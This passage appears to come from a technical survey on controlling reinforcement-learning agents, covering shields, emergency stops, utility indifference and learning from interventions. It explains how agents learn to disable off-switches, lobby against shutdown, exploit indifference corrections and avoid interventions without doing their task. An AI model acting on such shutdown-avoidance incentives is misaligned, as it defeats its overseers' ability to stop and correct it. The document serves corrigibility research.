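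One version used a simple rule based on the predicted height of the half-cheetah's body after the next step. This rule prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. A perfect safety record during training is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself has become safe. Wagener and colleagues think that the rule sometimes left no permitted action. An agent can then collect more reward on the way into such a state than it loses to the penalty at the end, so it never learns to avoid the state. Versions that looked several steps ahead did not have this problem.

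### When a small risk is acceptable

A shield that tolerates no risk can make a task impossible. On a slippery floor, for example, almost any useful movement might end in an accident. Heck and colleagues measured this in a 5-by-3 grid with slippery patches and a pit. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. A classical shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

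Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can keep both guarantees of the classical version if the designer accepts a small overall risk. Suppose a robot enters the left or the right corridor with equal probability, and each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash. If the designer accepts a 50% risk of a crash, a robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors, whichever it is, meets the limit, but a robot that takes it in both always crashes.

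The shield can observe only the current run, so when the robot chooses the short cut in the left corridor, the shield cannot tell what the robot would have done in the right one. If the shield blocks the short cut, it interferes with a robot that meets the limit. If it allows the short cut in both corridors, it fails to stop the robot that always crashes.

An earlier compromise, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it raises the risk too much in a single step, so many small risks can add up. In a power-management task with a tolerance of 1%, a δ-shield allowed every action a reward-seeking agent chose, and the probability of the bad outcome was 47.9%.

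Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from a record of the agent's choices. They begin with the classical shield and consider the recorded choices one by one. They add a choice to the permitted set only if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged set allows would still meet the limit. In the corridor example, the shield permits the short cut on whichever side comes first in the record and then blocks it on the other side. In the grid with the pit, the shield allowed 97% of the agent's choices at a tolerance of 20%, but only 20% of them at a tolerance of 10%. At 5%, it allowed no more than the classical shield.

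The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the left-hand short cut on one run and the right-hand one on another, because each is acceptable by itself, and the robot would crash every time.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield the information missing in the corridor example. Their agent has a risk budget, and with every action it must also assign a budget to each possible next state. The expected budget after the step may not exceed the current one. With a current budget of 50%, the robot can assign 100% to the left corridor and 0% to the right, or the other way round, but not 100% to both. Under mild assumptions, their shield rules out every unsafe policy with almost no loss for safe ones. However, the agent has more to decide, and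 in practice Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a rule of thumb to help it divide the budget.

### When the model is wrong or incomplete

All these guarantees depend on knowing how the environment behaves. A designer who lacks a model can estimate one from data, but observed frequencies are misleading when the sample is small. If a manoeuvre caused no crash in ten trials, its observed crash rate is zero, and a shield based on that rate will permit it freely.

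Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a range of probabilities and build the shield for the worst case within it. By the formula they use, a 95% interval extends up to a risk of 31% after ten trials without a crash, but only to about 0.4% after a thousand. The shield starts strict and becomes more permissive as data accumulate.

The experiments compared shields based on simple estimates with shields based on ranges in media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields based on ranges kept to the limit throughout and approached the performance of a shield with a perfect model as the data grew. In one version of Pacman, however, the ranges were so wide at small sample sizes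 that no shield could meet the limit, so there was no permitted set of actions. The samples also came from a simulator, where a program could try dangerous actions any number of times.

In the real world, the agent has to collect the data itself, and the shield restricts which data it can collect. If the shield wrongly blocks an action, the agent never collects the data that would show the action is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates the shield from new experience, so its agent also has to explore beyond the permitted actions, which reduces safety somewhat.

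*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a similar process that explicitly accounts for risk. Its shield begins with cautious bounds on unknown quantities, such as how well the brakes work. Each time the system uses data to tighten the bounds, it uses up part of a fixed safety budget, since the new bounds could be wrong. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are, but the agent can continue to learn within them. The total can still grow over a long training run, since a thousand episodes with a new budget of 0.0001 each can use up 0.1.

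A correct model is of little use if the agent misjudges its state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses this by having the perception system report a set of possible states. The shield then assigns permitted actions to each set. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states, and ten states give 1,023 sets, so it can be better to compute the shield only for the sets that come up during operation.

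### An agent that depends on the limit

Some limits are available only during training. For example, a simulator can provide a list of exactly which actions are valid, but a physical robot has no such list. Zabounidis and colleagues tested the effect of removing the mask in Craftax, a game in which the agent collects resources, makes tools and explores dungeons. They trained agents with PPO and ran each setting four times.

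| Training | Average return with the true mask | Average return without the true mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and a classifier with a standard loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and a classifier with a policy-weighted loss | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Zabounidis and colleagues found that an agent trained with an action mask performed slightly better with the mask on than an agent trained without one, but its performance collapsed when they removed the mask. It had never needed to tell valid actions from invalid ones. In a much simpler game, removing the mask reduced the return from 1.0 to 0.3.

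Training without a mask avoids this dependence but causes a different problem. The agent tries to descend in places without stairs, gains nothing, and lowers the probability of descending. Because one network controls its behaviour everywhere, the probability also falls at staircases it hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of such an action when the agent first reaches a place where it is valid is at most

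e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression that has built up so far. Craftax has 43 actions, so the probability starts at about 0.023, and a K of 5.5 is enough to push it below 0.0001. In the experiment, it fell below this level within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. A penalty for invalid actions can be expected to spread in the same way, so it may teach an agent to avoid an action even where the action is harmless and necessary.

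The classifier in the table addresses both problems. During training, the true mask controls the agent's choices while the network also learns to predict which actions are valid. Afterwards, these predictions replace the mask. The policy-weighted loss gives the most weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour, which accounts for most of the difference between 21.2 and 43.2. However, the classifier is about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game but would be far too low if each error could injure somebody. The method also needs correct labels during training.

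An agent that has learned to respect a limit may not keep respecting it. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move, which the Blocker then stopped. While the agent continued to learn, it attempted the move about 0.012 times per episode, even though each attempt brought a large penalty. Because it rarely attempted the move, it gradually forgot how bad the move was. When the researchers stopped the learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and it reached zero only when the agent also always took its most probable action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs to keep the Blocker.

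## Emergency commands: stopping the agent or moving it to a safe state

With overrides and permitted sets, the agent is expected to continue its task. An emergency command is for situations where it should not, for example because a shield's model has turned out to be wrong. The behavior that designers substitute for the agent's choice determines how safe the stop is and what the agent learns from it.

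### Ending the episode, freezing, or running a routine

In a simulator, the easiest way to stop an agent is to end the episode. The environment resets, and the learning algorithm assumes no reward follows the last step, so the Q-learning target for that step is just the reward r. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models shutdown in an equivalent way, as a move into a state that the agent can never leave and where its reward is always 0.

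A supervisor can also freeze the agent where it is. The episode then continues, and the agent still receives any per-step penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A permanently frozen agent receives a total discounted penalty of 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, whereas an agent whose episode ends receives no further penalty. An agent that expects only further losses therefore has a reason to provoke a stop that ends the episode, but not a freeze.

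The most demanding design is a fixed routine that brings the system to a safe state, for example by landing a drone or steering a car onto the hard shoulder. Somebody has to decide in advance which states are safe and check that the routine can reach one from any state the agent might be in. A simulator can do without such a routine, but a real machine can keep moving or fall when its controller stops sending commands.

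### Why an immediate halt can be dangerous

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that has started constructing a building when someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it could endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has begun, parts of it must stay active for hours or days, which defeats much of the button's purpose.

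Ordinary industrial robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in its technical manual that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let a robot's arm drop on a worker. Cutting the pressure in an emergency could also drop the arm if nothing else held it up. According to the manual, electric robots can stop or power down faster and more safely.

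Engineers deal with this by specifying how a machine must stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of the company's robot arms:

| Stop category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts the power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The robot brakes in a controlled way | Off once the robot has stopped |
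| 2 | The robot brakes in a controlled way | On |

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a steel plate along a path that passes 20 centimetres above a worker's hands. In a category 1 stop, the arm comes to rest somewhere on that path. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can then leave its path. The plate might then hit the worker.

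A controlled stop is gentler but needs a working controller. Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related parts of its control system develop a fault. In the second case, the parts needed for a controlled stop may have failed.

A learned policy makes a category 1 stop harder. A conventional robot can slow down along its programmed path, but an agent that picks each action as it goes has no such path. If the policy steered while the robot braked, the agent would still be in control when it should not be. The designers therefore need a separate braking routine, such as the verified fallback plans in Krasowski and colleagues' survey. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on, so the robot can restart quickly, but if its policy simply resumes, the stop amounts to a short override.

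Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* distinguishes the emergency stop, a safety function that a single human action must start, from the stop category, which describes how the machine comes to a halt. The safety manual *Robot stopping functions* lets installers choose category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop. Both documents call it a complementary measure, and the manual forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. The same caution makes sense for a learning agent. The stop works only if somebody notices the danger in time, so it can't replace a permitted set.

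### How the model of the stop decides the incentive

Because a conventional robot does not learn, engineers can specify an emergency stop without considering whether the robot will try to avoid it. A learning agent may have an incentive to avoid the stop, depending on how its designers represent the stop in training.

In a simplified version of the Off-Switch gridworld, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route takes five steps, but a supervisor has a 50% chance of freezing the robot on the way, leaving it with no reward. A detour takes seven steps and passes a switch that disables the stop. The reward arrives on the last step, so the robot discounts it four times on the direct route and six times on the detour.

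| How the learner treats freezing | Value of the direct route | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As part of the environment | 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 | Detour |
| As an imposed action, which it ignores | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 | Direct route |

When freezing counts as part of the environment, the agent treats it like a trap on the direct route. The detour to disable the stop takes two extra steps, which reduce the reward's value by 19%, so the agent does better by disabling the stop whenever the chance of a freeze is above 19%.

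If the command layer records every frozen step as the action "wait", as it would for an override, a Q-learning agent's estimate for moving forward stays at its full value.

The supervisor behaves the same way in both cases. A robot on the direct route actually earns 0.328 on average, and the robot that ignores freezing earns about 0.2 less per run than it would by taking the detour.

If the stop cuts the power or ends the episode, the robot takes no further actions for the command layer to record as "wait". The designer can still keep the stop from affecting what a Q-learning agent learns by calculating the last target as though the run had continued. That target is r + γ · (the highest Q-value in the state where the robot stopped), instead of r alone.

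None of this helps with an agent that plans ahead and correctly predicts that somebody may stop it. Riedl and Harrison also reject two simpler fixes. Switching off learning during a stop does not help if the trial still ends early and earns less reward. Hiding the button from the agent's sensors does not help either, because the agent can learn that locking a certain door leads to longer trials, even if it has no representation of the button behind that door.

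### Compensating the agent for a stop

Another approach is to give the agent extra reward when somebody stops it. Suppose the supervisor freezes the robot on its third step, two steps before it would have reached the goal. At that moment, the goal is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the robot. If the learning algorithm credits the robot with 0.81, the direct route is worth 0.656 with or without a freeze, so the robot no longer gains by taking the detour, which is worth 0.531.

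The compensation has to be the right size. With a compensation of 0.6, the direct route is worth 0.571, so the robot takes it, but it would still disable the stop if it found a way to do so that lost less reward. With a compensation of 1, a freeze is worth 0.81 from the start, more than reaching the goal, so the robot does better by getting frozen.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests whether an agent will try to hasten or delay a stop command, using a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, the reward for each petrol car is −2. The agent can divert some production capacity into lobbying for an earlier or later press. If the reward for each electric car is exactly 2 after the press, the agent does not lobby. At 1.5 it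 lobbies for a delay, and at 2.5 for an earlier press. To prevent lobbying, the designers would have to know the right figure before they started the agent.

Too much compensation can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless proposes giving agents shutdown as their goal, so that an agent that found a way to escape human control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. Goldstein is less worried than Soares and colleagues that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down.

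### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a way to get the balance right without knowing the value of the agent's plans in advance. In its scenario, a person with a finger on a detonator guards an AI whose motives are uncertain. An AI that planned to turn against people would first have to gain control of the detonator. But if it valued being destroyed exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably skip this step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

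Armstrong ties the detonation to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, where X = 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives. Among all possible futures that share the same history up to X, those with X = 1 get an adjusted utility:

new utility = old utility − (expected utility if X = 1) + (expected utility if X = 0)

On average, both outcomes are now worth the same to the AI, so it has no reason to influence X. The designers can apply this correction without understanding the AI's utility function.

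Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal task and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does

f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

f is recalculated for each action the agent considers. If an action leads to an expected 10 from the task and 1 from shutting down, f is 9, so the total is 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If a lucky find raises the value of the task to 12, f rises to 11. After a press, f is fixed, so the agent can gain only by shutting down properly. Before a press, it chooses as though nobody will ever press the button. In the route example, it therefore compares 0.656 with 0.531 and takes the direct route, this time even if it knows all about the supervisor.

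The expected values used to set the compensation have to refer to the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the compensation equals the value the agent expects once it has reached the place where the button works. It shows that the agent can then still have a reason to avoid that place, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

The main objection is that an agent can exploit its assumption that a press is impossible. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well.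 The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely. On a larger scale, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange for people to shut it down in all but the best outcomes.

Armstrong's original version seems less vulnerable, because the agent cannot link a quantum measurement to the result of a coin toss. But when people press a button in response to what they see, an agent can influence whether they press it.

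The agent also has no incentive to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that a one-off correction of this kind makes an agent pursue its old goal until a planned change and its new goal afterwards. They add that deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, and suggest making the correction slightly unequal so that it is more stable.

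Designers could instead make the agent believe that nobody will stop it. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues against this, because an advanced system could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and might change them back.

### A simulated world after the stop

Riedl and Harrison propose letting the agent keep working in a simulation. When someone presses their modified button, the physical robot halts and switches to remote control. The agent's sensor data then come from a virtual copy of its surroundings, and its commands move a virtual body. The agent keeps stacking virtual boxes and receiving reward for them, so its data contain no loss of reward that it could connect with the button.

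Returning the agent to the real world is harder, because the operator may have driven the robot far from its work. If the agent took over again right away, it would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent. One uses a fixed policy to bring the physical robot back, while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. Once the physical robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the system copies the Q-values learned in the simulation into the robot and ends the simulation.

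In the small grid where an ordinary Q-learner had learned to disable the button, the agent left the modified button alone and earned 9,967 points per trial, as many as it earned without interruptions. But some of those points were for virtual work, since the real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from its work cell or on its way back.

Without the two-stage return, the agent earned 9,758 points and still left the button alone, but only because of the layout. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the work cell, this agent disabled the button every time, while the full version did not.

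This method requires a simulation that matches reality closely, which is much harder to build for a building site than for a grid. If the simulated task is harder than the real one, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to disable itself to enter the simulation. Emergencies also tend to involve things designers did not foresee, so the simulation is likely to be least accurate when somebody presses the button. If the supervisor stopped the robot for doing something dangerous, the simulation may keep rewarding that behaviour, even though a stop can be a useful sign that the behaviour was wrong. Riedl and Harrison offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code, because it could discover the switch to the simulation.

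### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent a way to refuse a stop command without penalty, then rewards it for not refusing, rather than hiding the command from it. The method covers any authorised change to an agent's goal, including shutdown.

With each action, the agent also chooses whether it would accept or refuse a stop. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to take a detour to disable the stop, so under its original goal it takes the direct route and refuses. The transformation then replaces the agent's reward with

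new reward = (Q-value of the action under the original goal, if the agent refuses stops) + δ if it accepts

where δ is a small bonus. The agent receives the first part whether or not it actually refuses. The new discount factor is 0, so the agent considers only its next reward and gains nothing by staying in operation. It can still pursue distant goals, because the Q-value already includes later rewards.

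In the route example with δ = 0.01, the values are:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, accept stops | 0.328 | 0.666 |
| Direct route, refuse stops | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Detour, accept stops | 0.531 | 0.541 |
| Detour, refuse stops | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts stop commands. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not directly reward preventing changes. The method does not reduce performance when nobody sends a stop signal, provided that the environment does not react to the agent's goal.

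Hudson tested the method in a gridworld based on Off-Switch, with one authorised and one unauthorised stop on the way to the goal. Each stop had a 90% chance of triggering when the agent crossed its tile, and the agent could disable either with a button. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times and tested it both with the unauthorised stop active and with it already disabled.

| Agent | Shut down by the authorised stop | Refused that stop | Disabled that stop |
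|---|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 6% and 8% | 78% and 86% | 11% and 0% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% and 2% | 0% | 63% and 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% and 92% | 0% | 3% and 0% |

The agents that could not refuse behaved like the robot that takes the detour, because removing the option to refuse gave them a reason to disable the stop. Agents given an extra reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, still shut down in only 9% of runs. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples in which they refused, which may have made acceptance harder to discover.

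The main difficulty is that refusal has to work at least some of the time during training, or the agent can't learn what its actions are worth when it refuses. The designers must therefore rely on the bonus to keep the agent from refusing. They could add a hard-wired stop that the agent cannot refuse, but if the agent learned about this stop, its Q-values would again include the loss from being stopped, and disabling the stop could again be worthwhile. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage an agent from disabling a stop when it can do so without losing reward, so disrupting the equipment should reduce the agent's reward. So far, Hudson has tested the method only in small gridworlds.

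### Accidental presses and broken buttons

As with overrides, an indifferent agent has no reason to look after its stop button or guard it against accidents. Suppose a box on a shelf is about to fall on the button. The robot could push the box back, but this would take one step and reduce the value of the direct route from 0.656 to 0.590. An indifferent agent gains nothing in return, so it leaves the box where it is.

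The agent also has no reason to build working stops into other machines. Soares and colleagues want an agent to make sure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands, and they prove that utility indifference does not meet this requirement. If the agent on the building site writes the software for the cranes, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them respond to the button. A crane that ignores the button lowers the expected value of a shutdown, but the correction f makes up for the loss.

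It is difficult to give an agent a reason to prevent accidental button presses without also giving it a reason to prevent deliberate ones. The agent would have to judge which presses people intend, and an agent with a flawed goal might well classify an unwelcome press as a mistake. Hudson's agents can treat authorised and unauthorised signals differently, but that doesn't separate deliberate presses from accidental ones, since a box falling on the official button also sends an authorised signal.

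Keeping the button working may be easier. Holtman describes a design that gives agents an incentive to protect the main parts of their safety mechanism, and proves that the design works in a large set of simplified worlds without hostile forces. Holtman also mentions a later result in which an agent meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements but is still less open to correction than people would like.

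Nayebi ranks five separate objectives in order of priority, with deferring to people first, keeping the switch accessible second and doing the task last. But in the single-step version, the second objective penalises any change in the probability that the switch works. On its own, it would discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch as much as from breaking a working one.

The button's physical design, rather than the agent, should probably guard against accidental presses. A cover or a recessed position makes them less likely. Designers can't require a second press as confirmation, because a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop. Some accidental stops will therefore still happen, but if the stop routine is safe, they mostly just waste time. An agent that decides which presses count could do far more harm by ignoring a real emergency stop.

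## When the agent should learn from being interrupted

Whether an agent should learn from a command depends on whether its reward function is right. If it is, a command is a disturbance, and the agent should learn its task as though nobody had intervened. Safe interruptibility formalises this aim. If the reward function is wrong or missing, a command may be the only evidence that the agent was doing something unacceptable, so the agent should learn from it. For example, the delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, so its operator's stops are its only evidence that it should slow down near people.

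The same operator may give some commands to correct the robot's behavior and others for unrelated reasons. Stopping the robot to let an ambulance pass does not mean it was driving badly, but a robot that learned from the stop might start to avoid that street. Designers therefore have to decide which commands the agent should learn from.

### Copying the supervisor

The most direct way to learn from an override is to treat the supervisor's action as a demonstration. In behavioural cloning, an agent learns to copy the action an expert took in each state. Small mistakes take the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes, so its losses can grow with the square of the length of the run. The DAgger algorithm reduces this to linear growth by letting the agent act and asking the expert for the right action in the states it reaches. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert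 takes over when the agent goes wrong, and the agent learns to copy what the expert did.

Copying a correction does not necessarily teach the agent to avoid the mistake. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment rather than to stay out of such situations. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that late interventions are therefore less effective training data than prompt ones. If the driver takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but perhaps not how to stay on the road.

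Copying also assumes that the supervisor acts well. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this with eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. After a person's correction, the arm needed an estimated 3.16 times as many steps to reach its goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30% of takeovers moved the arm further from its goal.

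### Penalising the step before an intervention

People often find it easier to recognise a mistake than to correct it. RLIF, proposed by Luo and colleagues, therefore learns from the decision to intervene. The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning combined a similar penalty with a game's score, but in RLIF it is the only reward. The supervisor may control the agent for a few steps after intervening, and an off-policy algorithm learns from all the data.

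A penalty also lowers the value of the actions that led to it, through discounted future rewards. With γ = 0.9, an action five steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.9⁵ = −0.59 if it makes the intervention certain. A car can therefore learn not to drift off course in the first place.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used a supervisor that was better at judging actions than at performing them. It intervened with high probability whenever it judged the agent's action to be worse than its own by more than a margin δ. A score of 100 corresponds to a good expert.

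| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, interventions on bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

Their theory gives a bound of the same kind:

reward lost ≤ (the smaller of the supervisor's two shortfalls) + δε / (1 − γ)

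The bound for RLIF includes two shortfalls. One is how far the supervisor's actions fall below the best policy, and the other is how far the policy behind its judgements falls below it. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's actions and from the policy behind its judgements. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the shortfall in the supervisor's actions, so a supervisor that acts poorly but judges well limits DAgger more than RLIF.

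The evidence from real supervisors is mixed. With a human operator, a robot arm trained with RLIF learned to insert a peg with 100% success after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. But when Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise each of two simulated tasks, agents trained with RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. The timing of real interventions may explain this. Across the eight participants, the robot's latest action was hardly worse before a takeover than at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, so a penalty on the last step often falls on the wrong action.

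Zhu and colleagues try to identify which action caused an intervention by learning a cost for every action. They compare stretches of behaviour and assume that a stretch that led to an intervention has a higher total cost than one that did not, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second. To make this comparison possible, supervisors report roughly how late they intervened. In simulated driving and humanoid control, agents trained this way crashed less without performing worse.

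### What avoiding interventions leaves open

Even with perfect timing, an agent can avoid interventions without doing its task. Pronovost and colleagues explain why using geometry. They describe the supervisor by φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention when the agent takes action a in state s. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

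d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes these frequencies add up to 1. The policy's intervention rate is then a weighted sum over all states and actions:

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-faced solid like a cube, but usually with many more dimensions. Because I is linear, the policies with the lowest intervention rate make up one face of this solid, which Pronovost and colleagues call the minimal-intervention face. It may be as small as a single corner. An agent that only tries to avoid interventions has no reason to prefer one policy on this face to another.

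The size of the face depends on when the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent departs from the best action, the face contains only the best policy. If the supervisor objects only to a single action in a single state, the face contains almost every policy that avoids that action there, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. When this difference is small, any policy that avoids interventions is nearly as good as the best such policy.

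If at least one policy avoids all interventions, the face is equivalent to a set of permitted actions in each state. The set can exclude an action even when φ is 0, because the action may lead to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. For example, a forklift may be going too fast to stop before it reaches a wall. The agent in effect learns a shield from the supervisor's behaviour, but it gets no reason to do anything useful within that shield.

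In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor intervened when the lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. In another task, a simulated two-legged runner bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

### Using a prior policy to choose

Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT, which starts from a prior policy π₀ that already contains some information about the task. For example, the agent may have learned it by copying demonstrations. RIFT maximises the expected discounted sum of

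−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the prior policy. The weight ω is small.

Suppose a robot's prior policy at a junction goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.1. A supervisor always stops the robot when it goes left, and the run ends after this one choice. RLIF uses an algorithm that favours random behaviour when rewards are equal, so the trained robot goes right or waits with probability 0.5 each. With RIFT and a very small ω, it goes right with probability 0.75 and waits with probability 0.25, which keeps the prior policy's three-to-one preference for going right over waiting.

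Pronovost and colleagues prove a general version of this. As ω approaches 0, RLIF behaves as though every permitted action earned a reward of 0, while RIFT behaves as though the reward were log π₀(a | s). They also prove that the optimal RIFT policy causes fewer interventions than the prior policy, unless the prior policy already causes as few as possible.

The agent acts until the supervisor stops it, and the supervisor never has to show it what to do. The system records a reward of −1 for the stopped step and 0 for the others. Residual Q-learning then adds this reward to the unknown reward implied by the prior policy's behaviour.

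In the experiments, a simulated supervisor usually stopped the agent when its action was worth less than the best one by more than a threshold B. For the lander, B was 1, 3 or 5, with higher values making the supervisor more lenient and the stops less informative. RLIF did well when stops were highly informative but deteriorated as they became less so. RIFT improved on the prior policy across the range, and its advantage was greatest with lenient supervisors and good prior policies. Pronovost and colleagues also tested the lander with supervisors who reacted late or made mistakes:

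| Supervision of the lander | Success rate, RLIF | Success rate, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and correct | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses a needed stop 99% of the time, at each step | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 80% of good runs needlessly | 47% | 92% |
| Stops about 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

Most of the RLIF figures have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, but the gap is clear in every row except the last. Needless stops do more damage than missed ones because they end the run before the agent can experience what would have come next.

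RIFT could also go beyond its prior policy. When the supervisor objected even to an expert's landing speed, the agent learned to approach more slowly and to circle back and try again if its first attempt failed. But when the rule for stopping the agent covered only the lander's horizontal movement, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground because the supervisor had never stopped them for landing hard.

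RIFT needs a useful prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when the face contains more than one pattern of behaviour, any fixed way of choosing among them is wrong for some reward function. To illustrate, they trained a prior policy only to avoid interventions, so that it contained no other information about the task. It succeeded nearly 50% of the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. They did not test RIFT with human supervisors, but its tolerance of delay is promising because people tend to intervene only after progress has stalled.

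### What each command reveals

Stops are the least specific of the three kinds of command. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to compare them by treating each command as a choice among the options the person had. The better the behaviour that follows from an option, the more likely the person is to choose it:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β · reward of the resulting behaviour)

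Here β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose β is 1, stopping is worth 0, and the robot thinks carrying on is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. A person would stop it with probability 0.27 if carrying on is worth 1, and 0.73 if it is worth −1. After a stop, the robot should therefore believe with probability 0.73 that carrying on would have been bad.

With a perfectly reliable person, each command rules out some possibilities completely. There are six ways to rank going left, going right and waiting from best to worst. If the robot is about to go left, the commands leave these rankings open:

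| Command | What the robot can infer | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|
| Override: go right | Right is better than left and better than waiting | 2 |
| Permitted set: right or wait | Left is not the best action | 4 |
| Emergency: stand still | Waiting is better than left | 3 |

The permitted-set row assumes that the operator's only alternative was to allow everything. In this one-step example, the stop is more informative than the permitted set, but over a longer run the permitted set can be more informative. A stop shows only that the operator preferred standing still to everything the robot was about to do, so if the robot had planned twenty more steps, it can't tell which of them was wrong. A permitted set identifies the forbidden actions and can apply in many places at once. For example, "avoid the rug" rules out every route across the rug.

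An override is the most specific command, but the table assumes a person who always chooses the best action. Participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues often chose worse actions than the robot, so an agent should use a low β for overrides like theirs.

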